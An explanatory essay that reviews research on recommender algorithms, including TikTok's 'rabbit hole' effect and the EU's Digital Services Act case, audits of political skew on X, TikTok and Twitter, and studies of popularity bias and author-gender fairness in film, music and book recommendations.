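Personalisation also varied widely between people. In the most personalised quarter of users, 74% of videos matched an earlier interest, compared with 31% in the least personalised quarter. The most personalised users also liked more of the videos they saw (14% compared with 3%) and saw more videos from accounts they followed (30% of their feeds compared with 2%). The researchers infer that liking and following are the main causes of personalisation, but this is partly circular, because they had used likes and follows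 to decide which videos counted as personalised.

Experiments with bots have produced more alarming results. Vombatkere and colleagues describe a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that used more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. When an account lingered on videos about depression, its watch time alone was often enough for TikTok to show it a stream of them. A bot with one scripted interest keeps watching the same kind of video, so its feed shows what TikTok would offer a person who responded only to sad videos. Most people don't behave that way, though a depressed teenager might come close.

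### The European Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators have focused on such users. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender appeared to break the Digital Services Act. The Commission wrote that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. It said this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and that minors and vulnerable adults are especially at risk.

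The legal question is whether TikTok met two duties of very large platforms, which is narrower than whether it makes people unhappy. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 of the Act requires these platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In the Commission's view, TikTok did neither adequately.

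The EU's investigation of TikTok began in February 2024. Officials obtained internal documents and data from the company and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they believe that material harmless on its own can do damage through repetition. In their judgment, TikTok's attempts to mix other subjects into the feed didn't work, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped having an effect after a while.

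Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that TikTok disputes the Commission's preliminary findings. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the case is. Officials say they must keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, and the Commission's announcement gives no figure for how many users end up in rabbit holes or how long they stay. Its description of the feed would also fit any recommender that learns from engagement, including one that reflects its users perfectly. The claims about TikTok's remedies are more informative, because if a user presses "not interested" and the videos come back, the feed is no longer following that user's stated wishes,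 even if their viewing time suggests they want those videos.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. Critics of engagement ranking propose something similar. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, a law that would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone.

### A taste discovered or a taste intensified?

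Suppose a group of people watch videos on ten subjects in January and mostly gardening videos by June. They may have liked gardening all along, and the recommender's predictions took a few months to reflect that. Or they may have started with a mild interest that grew because they saw so much of it. Their viewing records would look the same in both cases, but only in the second would the recommender have changed what they want. Nguyen's phrase "developing preferences" could describe either.

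An experiment could separate the two. In January, the platform would offer everyone a random selection of videos and record how often they watched the gardening ones. It would then randomly assign half of them to the ordinary feed and half to a feed that limited each subject to, say, a fifth of the videos. In June, everyone would get another random selection. The invented figures below show what different explanations predict.

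| Share of randomly offered gardening videos that people watch | January | June, ordinary feed | June, varied feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste discovered | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Taste intensified | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| People tired of the subject | 60% | 45% | 55% |

The comparison between the two feeds matters more than the change since January, because gardening may become more appealing in spring, which would raise both June figures equally.

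Among the studies here, the podcast experiment comes closest to testing whether consumption narrows over time. Holtz and colleagues followed the users for about eleven weeks after it ended, and the differences between the two groups quickly shrank or disappeared. That suggests the personalised suggestions had changed what people played without giving them lasting new tastes. During the experiment, the personalised group's listening was also about 3% less varied in parts of the app that the experiment did not touch, which the researchers read as a possible sign that people's preferences had shifted. A simpler explanation is that the row of suggestions vanished as soon as someone played a podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to look for it elsewhere in the app.

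Two weeks of ten suggestions is far less exposure than months of TikTok, so the result can't be applied to short video. TikTok may have better evidence. Martin reports, citing Bloomberg, that when the company made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing the two groups' later choices could show whether the repetition had strengthened people's interest in those subjects. According to an internal review, the control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Researchers who want to know whether feeds intensify tastes would do better to start with a harmless subject, such as gardening.

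## Whether ranking favours some political content

A feed can show more of one party than another without covering fewer subjects. Most recent social media audits that looked for such a skew found a lean to the right. The lean is harder to explain than to measure because it could have several causes. One side may publish more, or its posts may attract more likes and replies. Users may lean that way themselves, or someone at the company may have decided to favour one side.

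These causes can also add up. Suppose right-wing accounts write 60 of every 100 political posts on a platform, and each further cause raises a right-wing post's chance of appearing by half relative to a left-wing post's.

| Causes at work | Right-wing share of political posts in the feed |
|---|---|
| Right-wing accounts post more | 60% |
| Their posts also draw more engagement | 69% |
| The user also leans right | 77% |
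| The company also boosts right-wing posts | 84% |

An auditor who finds that 77% of a feed is right-wing cannot tell from that figure whether the ranking caused it. Right-wing accounts might have written 77% of the posts, in which case the ranking did not increase their share.

### When one side publishes more

In 2019 Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos published an audit of Top Stories, the box of news articles that Google shows with many search results. The articles in the box leaned left, but so did the news available at the time, and Google's selection exaggerated that lean only slightly. Comparing the box with an equal split between left and right would have attributed to Google a skew that came mostly from the supply of articles.

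Tests of social media before German elections are open to the same mistake. Before the federal election of February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested what TikTok, X and Instagram would recommend to a non-partisan user. Nieman Lab explains that it used new accounts on factory-reset devices so that the platforms had no past behaviour on which to base recommendations. Mezha.Media (2025) reports that the accounts followed the conservative CDU, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the far-right AfD, along with their leaders. The testers also engaged with posts from all four parties, for instance by watching each video for at least 30 seconds. The AfD figures below come from Kowatek's *Study of TikTok, X ‘For You’ feeds in Germany*.

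| | TikTok | X | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended political posts that supported the AfD | 78% | 64% | – |
| Political posts that leaned right | 74% | 72% | 59% |

The two rows come from different counts, so TikTok's AfD figure can be higher than its figure for the right as a whole.

Because the accounts treated the parties alike, their own leanings are unlikely to explain the result. The supply of party content could explain much of it. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* describes a study of election hashtags in which the other parties could not match the AfD on TikTok. The Greens were almost absent there and put their effort into Instagram, which would also help explain why Instagram's lean was the mildest of the three platforms.

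In Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state that voted on 6 September 2026, much of the supply of political content came from Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's lead candidate, who used to work in marketing. He had almost half as many TikTok followers as the state had eligible voters, according to NPR's *Germany's far-right poised for power in state election* (2026). A University of Potsdam study found that his was by far the most visible political account, as reported in Baack's *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (2026). Potsdam researchers had found a similar pattern before three eastern state elections in 2024. They created 30 profiles of invented 18-year-olds and analysed more than 75,000 videos, and AfD content appeared to reach a much larger audience than that of other parties (DW's *TikTok likely helped far right in German elections*).

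Visibility is weak evidence of how much TikTok's ranking contributed, though. It also depends on how often an account posts and how people respond, as well as how widely TikTok distributes the videos. Some of Siegmund's followers may have found him through earlier recommendations. Interviewed by Moraht (2026) in *AfD auf Tiktok*, the researcher Jakob Ohme discusses both the party's strategy and the platforms' algorithms as influences on its reach, and explains why the algorithms are still hard to study.

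Global Witness tested TikTok again before the Saxony-Anhalt vote, and seven of its eight accounts saw more right-wing than left-wing posts. If each account had been equally likely to lean either way, seven or more would have leaned right only 3.5% of the time, so chance is not a good explanation. Wannenmacher (2026), in *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, checked the figures for the fact-checking site Mimikama, found an arithmetic error in the report, and looked into what Global Witness had counted as "right". If that category included both mainstream conservatives and the AfD, the results could not show which of them had gained. One AfD candidate also dominates TikTok in the state, so even a feed that favoured no party would probably show a lot of the AfD.

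### Twitter's chronological control group

Huszár and colleagues removed most of the effect of how much each party tweets by comparing how far the same tweets travelled in chronological and ranked feeds. Twitter had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, and by 2020 this control group included nearly two million accounts that were active every day. The researchers compared it with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. A party that tweets constantly appears more often in both feeds, so its output alone does not give it a high amplification score.

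They identified 3,634 accounts belonging to members of parliament in seven countries and tracked their tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020. A user had "encountered" a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each party, they calculated

amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of chronological users reached) − 1

A score of 100% therefore means that ranking doubled the party's reach. The researchers counted only users in the politician's own country and left out plain retweets.

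They then compared the largest mainstream party of the left with the largest of the right. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, ranking amplified the right-wing party more. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada and the UK:

| | Main left-wing party | Main right-wing party |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 43% | 167% |
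| United Kingdom | 112% | 176% |

Excluding prime ministers and other senior officials produced similar results. Being in government did not explain the results either, since Conservatives governed the UK but were in opposition in Canada. Where far-left or far-right parties held a substantial number of seats, Twitter's ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties.

The researchers analysed about 100 million tweets that linked to American news articles. Ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and strongly right-wing outlets marginally more than strongly left-wing ones. The details depended on which organisation's ratings were used, because the two organisations disagreed about which outlets were left-wing.

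The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers scored politicians individually. Scores ranged from below zero to 400%, and the researchers found no significant link between a politician's score and party. This is compatible with the party results because a party's reach counts each person once, even if several of its politicians reach them. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in chronological feeds and 150 in ranked feeds. Each politician then scores 50%. If no one in the chronological feeds sees both of a party's politicians, each party reaches 200 people there. A party whose politicians also reach different people in ranked feeds reaches 300, so it scores 50% too. If the other party's politicians reach many of the same people in ranked feeds, and only 240 people in total, that party scores 20%.

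The finding is therefore that ranking spread right-wing parties' tweets to more people. It does not establish that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

Supply may still have a small effect on the scores, since a party that already reaches half of chronological users can't score above 100%. Twitter assigned people to the groups at random, so users' leanings do not differ between them, but only the ranked feed responds to those leanings. If right-wing users were keener than left-wing users to like their own politicians' tweets, ranking would have shown those tweets to more people.

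Engagement is the most likely explanation, although Huszár and colleagues did not test it. They mention research suggesting that parties use Twitter differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation of French Twitter adds some support. It ranked tweets only by predicted likes and retweets, and still helped the right more than the left. A deliberate boost for conservatives would probably have shown up in individual politicians' scores, and Germany would have had to be left out of it. However, the study by Huszár and colleagues can't rule out a deliberate boost, and most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

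### Accounts with no politics of their own

Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* from October to November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty were new accounts that followed nobody, so they had no political leaning for the recommender to respond to. Another 30 followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, and 30 followed a balanced mixture. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything. The researchers collected 9.79 million tweets and studied those by people the accounts did not follow, giving more weight to tweets near the top of the feed.

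The accounts that did not follow anyone saw more right-leaning content. This table shows how X divided exposure among the accounts it recommended to them most. The remaining exposure went to accounts with no clear political affiliation.

| | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 accounts | 30% | 13% |
| Top 50 accounts | 35% | 22% |
| Top 100 accounts | 31% | 21% |

The accounts that followed a balanced set of people got a roughly even mix of recommendations, so following a few people on each side was enough to remove the default lean. The partisan accounts mostly saw people who shared their politics. Left-leaning accounts saw less of Elon Musk, who owns X, than the balanced accounts did, and right-leaning accounts saw less of several liberal commentators than the balanced accounts did.

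Users' own politics can't explain what the new accounts saw. The accounts did have to pick at least three interests at sign-up, but the researchers chose these at random. Supply and engagement are both possible explanations. The right may have had more prominent accounts on X by late 2024, and X mostly recommended prominent accounts. Ye and colleagues also point to reports that X gives priority to paying subscribers, which might help political influencers who pay. Such a rule would be deliberate, but its purpose would not necessarily be political.

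*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, a more recent audit, compared each account's For You feed with its chronological feed and found a right-wing lean even in the feeds of left-leaning accounts.

| Change caused by ranking | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1% (not significant) | −17% |

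X's ranking showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts, by almost the same margin as it did for right-leaning accounts. If it had merely followed people's politics, left-leaning accounts would have seen more left-leaning posts. The two audits are compatible because Ye and colleagues compared partisan accounts with balanced ones, not with chronological feeds.

If the strangers whose posts X adds to the For You feed are more often right-wing, that may explain part of the increase. Toxic posts rose by 80% for left-leaning accounts and did not change significantly for right-leaning ones, which fits the suggestion that X shows Democrats posts they argue with. The 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's ranking promoted conservative content.

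### How X can tell left from right

X can sort people by their politics without asking about them. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines "Who to follow", X's box of suggested accounts. A browser extension recorded more than 2.5 million of these suggestions made to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024.

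X matches accounts to users much as it matches posts, by comparing lists of numbers, with 256 numbers for each account. Outsiders can't see those numbers, so the researchers searched for a set that best reproduced the suggestions the volunteers had received. They then tested this reconstruction on suggestions they had held back. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it had not, the reconstruction scored the suggested one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is a fairly rough approximation of X's system.

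The researchers had estimates of political position for 8,249 of the accounts, based on which members of parliament each followed and calibrated with surveys. They looked for the combination of the 256 numbers that best matched these estimates. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.56 for age and 0.38 for gender. Chance alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 with 256 numbers and this many accounts.

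The match is partly built in, because the researchers used follows to estimate people's politics, and the follower network also had a large influence on the reconstruction. But X uses follows too. A system trained to suggest accounts will learn to separate left from right if people's follows already divide that way, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that X's system did so without anyone designing it to.

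They also tried removing the political information from the 256 numbers. The simulated suggestions became more politically varied, while the topics that the suggested accounts posted about hardly changed (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical). X might therefore be able to suggest equally relevant accounts with less political sorting. European data protection law may give it a reason to, since the law forbids companies from processing data that reveal political opinions unless the person consents. It is unsettled whether the law covers opinions that software infers by itself.

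The study explains how a feed can come to match users' political leanings. It is not evidence that the system favours the right, because a system that accurately sorts people by their politics could treat both sides alike.

### Likes, comments and TikTok's Republican lean

The most thorough test of the engagement explanation is an audit of TikTok by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. *Nature* published the final version in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. The researchers created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks before the election and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos favourable to one party on the first day, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. Technical failures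 and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, leaving 323 for analysis.

Three language models labelled the TikTok videos by majority vote. A video counted as Republican if it praised Republicans or attacked Democrats, and as Democratic if it did the reverse. Republican test accounts received about 12% more videos that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Videos attacking Democrats were especially likely to be shown to the opposing side. Democratic accounts received 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's own videos, while Republican accounts received 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's.

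Ibrahim and colleagues then simulated 48 versions of a feed that picked videos in proportion to public measures of popularity such as likes, comments, plays and followers. In the real feeds, the Republican share of videos exceeded the Democratic share by about 20 percentage points. None of the simulated feeds came close to that gap, and most leaned Democratic. Republican videos did better on four measures (comments, likes, plays and shares), but even the best combination of those four explained only 5.7% of the gap.

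TikTok also has measures that outsiders can't see. For one of these to explain the whole gap, Republican videos would have to outperform Democratic ones on it 9.4 times as strongly as they did on the four public measures combined. The researchers think this is unlikely, but it may be more plausible than it sounds, because other audits suggest that TikTok responds most to watching, and people can watch a video to the end without liking it or commenting. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. This fits the prominence of attacks in the feeds, but it would apply to attacks by either side.

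The evidence on the supply of partisan videos is mixed. Among the 50 most followed channels on each side, Democratic ones had published more videos (about 84,000 against 49,000) and collected more likes, but Republican ones had more followers. The pattern may be different among smaller creators. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that supply was uneven and that its experiment reproduced some of the imbalance.

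Real users' leanings could matter too, even though the study used scripted bots. If Democrats watch Republican videos more than Republicans watch Democratic ones, TikTok might learn the pattern and apply it to any account that resembles a Democrat's. The researchers looked for this pattern in the comments and found no sign of it. About 13% of comments under Democratic videos favoured Republicans, and 10% of those under Republican videos favoured Democrats. But comments are again a weak substitute for viewing, since this test would miss a Democrat who watches a Trump rally in horror but doesn't comment.

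Trump's name was in two of the six hashtags that Democratic channels used most, so another possibility is that TikTok classifies an account that has watched 400 videos criticising Trump as interested in him, and recommends videos by his supporters. None of the tests above would detect this.

The audit gives strong evidence that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently, and good evidence that visible popularity was not the reason. It does not show that anyone at TikTok intended the difference, which could be due to factors the researchers could not measure.

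### Skews that nobody programmed

An owner who openly takes sides may be able to draw attention to a party without altering the platform's software. On 20 December 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that "only the AfD can save Germany". *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found a spike in engagement with posts by Alice Weidel, the AfD's leader, after this post. In January people engaged with AfD posts about twice as often as they had between mid-November and mid-December. *The Musk Effect* (Marsh and Scott, 2025) found that references to Musk and his support for the party dominated the most viral election posts by German politicians and by groups opposed to the far right.

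A ranking that rewards engagement would have spread such posts more widely whether or not X's engineers had changed it. Some of the engagement may have come from bots or unusually active groups of users. Global Witness's figures for X, collected shortly before the vote, can't separate a change in the ranking from the effect of Musk's own posts.

Language models used as curators can also produce a political skew, and in the published tests it goes the other way. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each of 5,400 trials, a model received 100 posts and picked ten. One of the six prompts said only "Rank these posts," while others asked for the most engaging, most informative or most controversial posts, for example.

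On Twitter/X, where the researchers could estimate authors' politics from their profiles and posts, the averages were as follows.

| Authors' leaning | Share of posts offered | Share of posts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 18% | 27% |
| Right | 43% | 39% |
| Unknown | 37% | 32% |

In Pagan and colleagues' study, the models increased left-leaning authors' average share of posts by half compared with the pool, but right-leaning authors still had more of the selected posts. Pagan and colleagues write that the models inverted the pool's political composition, which overstates the shift.

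None of the four explanations fits this result well. The researchers compared the selections with the posts on offer, which accounts for supply. The models received only the text, without like counts or authors' names, and were not choosing for any particular user. Nobody instructed them to favour a party. The skew must come from what the models learned in training, and it was probably indirect. The models favoured news over posts about daily life, and polarised posts over milder ones, and the left-leaning authors in this pool may have written more posts of the favoured kinds. The prompt also mattered, because the left's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers asked for posts likely to be popular.

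The main weakness is that other language models guessed the post authors' politics and could not do so for more than a third of them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a follow-up, uses X posts linked to their authors' answers in YouGov surveys. These selections were also not personalised, as real feeds are. The question is still a practical one, because Musk announced in October 2025 that X's ranking would move to Grok, his company's language model, and Bluesky has launched a tool that builds feeds with Anthropic's Claude. A platform that replaced predicted engagement with a language model's judgement might unintentionally change the political lean of its feed.

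### What would separate the explanations

Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern in a platform's own records.

| Main cause | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| One side posts more | Each side has the same share of the feed as of the posts available to it |
| One side's posts draw more engagement | Posts that users respond to equally often get equal exposure, whichever side they come from |
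| Users lean one way | Left-leaning and right-leaning users' feeds lean in opposite directions, and new accounts' feeds don't lean |
| The company favours one side | Posts with equal predicted engagement get unequal exposure |

The third pattern cannot fully explain the results on X, because new accounts saw more right-leaning content in 2024 and left-leaning accounts' feeds shifted to the right in the 2026 audit. Testing the other patterns requires a log of every candidate post for a user's feed, with the engagement the software predicted and what the user did.

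Such a log would also reveal errors in the predictions. Suppose the software predicts that users will like 3% of the posts they see from each side, but they like 3% of the right-wing posts and 4% of the left-wing ones. The ranking then gives left-wing posts less exposure than accurate predictions would, although the company has written no rule against them and users have not asked for this. A study based only on the published code would miss the error.

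Intention to favour one side is harder to establish than any of these patterns. Giving replies a large weight may help whichever side provokes more arguments, but the engineers who chose the weight may have wanted only to keep people on the app. Investigators would need the company's internal experiments and messages, as well as its logs, to find out whether it knew about the political effect and kept the weight anyway.

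## Whether recommendations widen gaps between groups of users and creators

Authors and musicians, like politicians, depend on recommendations to reach an audience, and a job seeker may never hear of a vacancy that a platform shows to somebody else. Users can also lose out, because a recommender that predicts most people's tastes well may predict a minority's badly. A model that is as accurate as possible on average can produce both kinds of inequality without anyone intending it.

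### Ninety comedy fans and ten opera fans

Matrix factorisation describes users' choices with a limited number of hidden attributes, so it captures patterns that many people share rather than each person's record. When there are more patterns than it can keep, it drops those that account for the least data, and these often belong to small groups.

Suppose 90 people like two comedies, 10 people like two operas, nobody likes both, and the software can keep only one pattern.

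| | Comedy 1 | Comedy 2 | Opera 1 | Opera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the 90 comedy fans like | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What the software predicts for them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What the 10 opera fans like | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What the software predicts for them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software gets 380 of the 400 entries right, or 95%. Keeping the opera pattern would have produced 180 mistakes instead of 20, so its choice minimizes errors. But it is wrong about everything the opera fans like, and it scores operas no higher than comedies for them.

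Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of this. If a majority and a minority like entirely different items, a low-rank approximation (a summary that keeps only a few patterns) can lose the minority's preferences, and the software then recommends the majority's favourites to the minority. Sympathetic members of the majority can prevent this by deliberately engaging with something the minority likes, which makes the minority's pattern large enough to keep. If they do this too much, the software starts to misclassify them as members of the minority.

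To test this, the researchers trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, using data from Goodreads, a site where readers log and rate what they read. The model mostly recommended popular books, even to readers with niche tastes. They then simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added a niche book to their shelves, along with older books by niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, but some users do try to influence other people's feeds. In a survey of 100 platform users by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 had engaged with something, or avoided it, for that reason.

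Real tastes overlap more than those of the comedy and opera fans. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) measured how much a standard low-rank method, principal component analysis, loses in practice. They used listening records from the music site Last.fm, covering 1,867 people and 1,529 artists. The method needed 78 patterns on average to halve its initial error for the most popular tenth of artists, and 455 for the least popular tenth.

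Very popular artists had a different problem, because some of the patterns described only a single star. Such a pattern shows who already listens to the star but doesn't help predict who else might. Giving less popular artists more weight when the software chose its patterns reduced both problems. With 32 patterns, the recommendations also included 52% more of the artists that the researchers had held back for testing, and a similar test on MovieLens films showed a gain of 16%. The standard method's poorer handling of less popular artists had therefore not made its recommendations better. However, Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over all users, so it is unclear how much of the gain went to people with unusual tastes.

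### Seventy romances and thirty action films

As the all-comedy feed illustrated, sorting by score can also remove a user's smaller interests when the predictions are correct. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a paper from Netflix, considers a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten films would contain seven romances and three action films. To measure how far a list departs from this, Steck uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of proportions:

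divergence = Σ share in history × ln(share in history / share in recommendations)

The sum runs over the genres. If a genre were missing from the recommendations, the formula would divide by zero, so Steck first blends the genre shares from the user's history into the recommended shares, giving the history a weight of 1%. The results for this viewer are as follows.

| Ten recommendations | Divergence |
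|---|---|
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 0 |
| 6 romances, 4 action films | 0.021 |
| 8 romances, 2 action films | 0.028 |
| 10 romances | 1.13 |

The measure is designed to be sensitive to the loss of small interests, so leaving out action films altogether scores about 40 times as badly as including one too few.

A recommender optimized only for accuracy would tend to produce the last row. The viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action (70 divided by 30). In the MovieLens data, the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular. So the viewer is slightly more likely to choose even the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film.

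Steck then reordered a matrix-factorisation model's recommendations for about 140,000 MovieLens users, varying the weight of calibration relative to the model's own scores. Steck measured accuracy as the share of held-back films that appeared in the first ten recommendations.

| Weight on calibration | Accuracy | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
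| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A weight of 0.2 reduced the divergence by almost a third with no measurable loss of accuracy, and a weight of 0.5 reduced it by 60% but lowered accuracy by about 5%. Near-perfect calibration cut accuracy by more than half.

The averages also hide large differences between users. For the tenth of users with the worst-calibrated recommendations, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched but almost none of the 50 films the model recommended. Steck points out that when people share an account, the interests of whoever watches least can similarly disappear from the recommendations.

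Calibration is limited because it reproduces the past, so a viewer who has never tried a documentary will never get one. Steck therefore suggests adding some genres from outside the user's history to the target.

### People who like obscure films

Popularity bias does not affect everyone equally. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorted 6,040 MovieLens users by how much of their profile consisted of popular films, meaning the top 20% by number of ratings. More than half of the films rated by the bottom fifth, the "niche" users, were not popular ones. For the top fifth, the "blockbuster" users, popular films made up more than 85% on average. The researchers then compared the films in each group's profiles with those that several algorithms recommended:

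excess popularity = (popularity of recommendations − popularity of profile) / popularity of profile

Every algorithm except random selection recommended films more popular than those in users' profiles, and the gap was largest for niche users. SVD++, a form of matrix factorisation, stayed closest to the mix of films users had rated.

The size of the difference partly follows from the formula. Suppose everyone gets the same list of films, which on average 30% of users have rated. For niche users whose own films average 10%, the excess is 200%, while for blockbuster users whose films average 20%, it is 50%. The same list suits the niche users' records less well, but a larger excess doesn't prove that the software treats them differently. Niche users had also rated more films, and the researchers note that people who rate a lot eventually run out of popular films to rate. Some niche users may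 therefore just be people who watch a lot of films.

Evidence on accuracy is more direct. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) repeated the analysis with books and found that most algorithms gave less accurate recommendations to readers with niche or varied tastes. Popularity bias also harmed readers of bestsellers, but to a different degree. *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) tested four algorithms on music, films, books and anime. More popular items received more recommendations in all 16 combinations, although the relationship was weak for one algorithm on the music data.

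Neglecting niche users may harm other users too. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that, in three datasets, more users were both very active and fond of niche items than chance would predict. Data from these users was especially valuable for improving recommendations, including those for mainstream users.

Recommendations can also affect users differently by sex. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the algorithms tested on Last.fm data intensified popularity bias for female users. This could add to the separate problem in the simulation where women's film profiles drifted towards the average of a mostly male population.

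Most of these studies replay old data, so they can't show how people would respond to a corrected list. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on a live service that matched recommendations to each user's taste for popular items. It reports that this can address popularity bias while keeping users interested and engaged.

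### Two advantages for the same items

Creators of less popular work lose exposure when recommenders favour hits. If those creators disproportionately belong to one social group, a recommender can disadvantage that group even without using group membership. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that researchers seldom look for this effect, partly because rating datasets rarely contain the necessary information.

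Biases can also combine. On MovieLens, about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings. High ratings are common because people mostly rate what they like. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets, including Goodreads books, and found that these high ratings were concentrated on popular items. Popular items therefore benefit from having both more ratings and higher ones.

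In one study, researchers converted each rating into a percentile among the ratings of the same item, which reduced the influence of high ratings on popular items. Across six algorithms, this distributed exposure more evenly among items with a negligible loss of accuracy. Whether that is fairer depends partly on why the popular items had high ratings, since some of them are presumably very good.

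### Women authors

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) tracked the share of books written by women from the library catalogue to the recommendation list. They matched book records with library data on authors' gender and calculated each share among books whose author's gender they knew.

| | Share of books by women | Share of readers' ratings and other actions on books by women |
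|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | 22.7% | – |
| Amazon | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Goodreads | 37.7% | 48.2% |

Women therefore received a larger share of readers' attention than of the catalogue on all three sites, and close to half on Goodreads. The researchers then produced 50 recommendations for each of 1,000 readers per dataset. Women had written about 45% of the books in the average Goodreads reader's profile. In the recommendations, their share ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on the algorithm and on whether it used star ratings or all recorded actions. The same readers could therefore get lists that favoured men more or less than their own reading did.

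An average can match readers' tastes even if the software ignores individual differences. The researchers therefore also estimated how closely each reader's recommendations followed that reader's profile:

log odds in recommendations = b + s × log odds in profile

Here the odds are the number of books by women divided by the number by men. If b is 0 and s is 1, the recommendations exactly reproduce the balance in the reader's profile. If s is 0.5 and b is still 0, a reader whose profile is 80% books by women (odds of 4) gets recommendations that are 67% by women (odds of 2).

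When the algorithms used all recorded actions, s was above 0.5 for most of them, so their recommendations reflected much of each reader's own leaning towards male or female authors. With star ratings alone, the recommendations reflected less of that leaning, and a reader with an evenly balanced profile typically got more books by men than by women. One version of matrix factorisation did not reflect readers' tastes at all. Its 50,000 BookCrossing recommendations came from just 69 books, and about 29% of the recommendations were for books by women.

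Changing the gender balance reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers reordered lists to include equal numbers of books by men and women, the better of their two methods reduced accuracy by 2% to 7% for algorithms that used all recorded actions on Goodreads. Matching each reader's own balance instead reduced it by at most about 4%. Accuracy fell much more for a few combinations, but those algorithms had performed badly to begin with.

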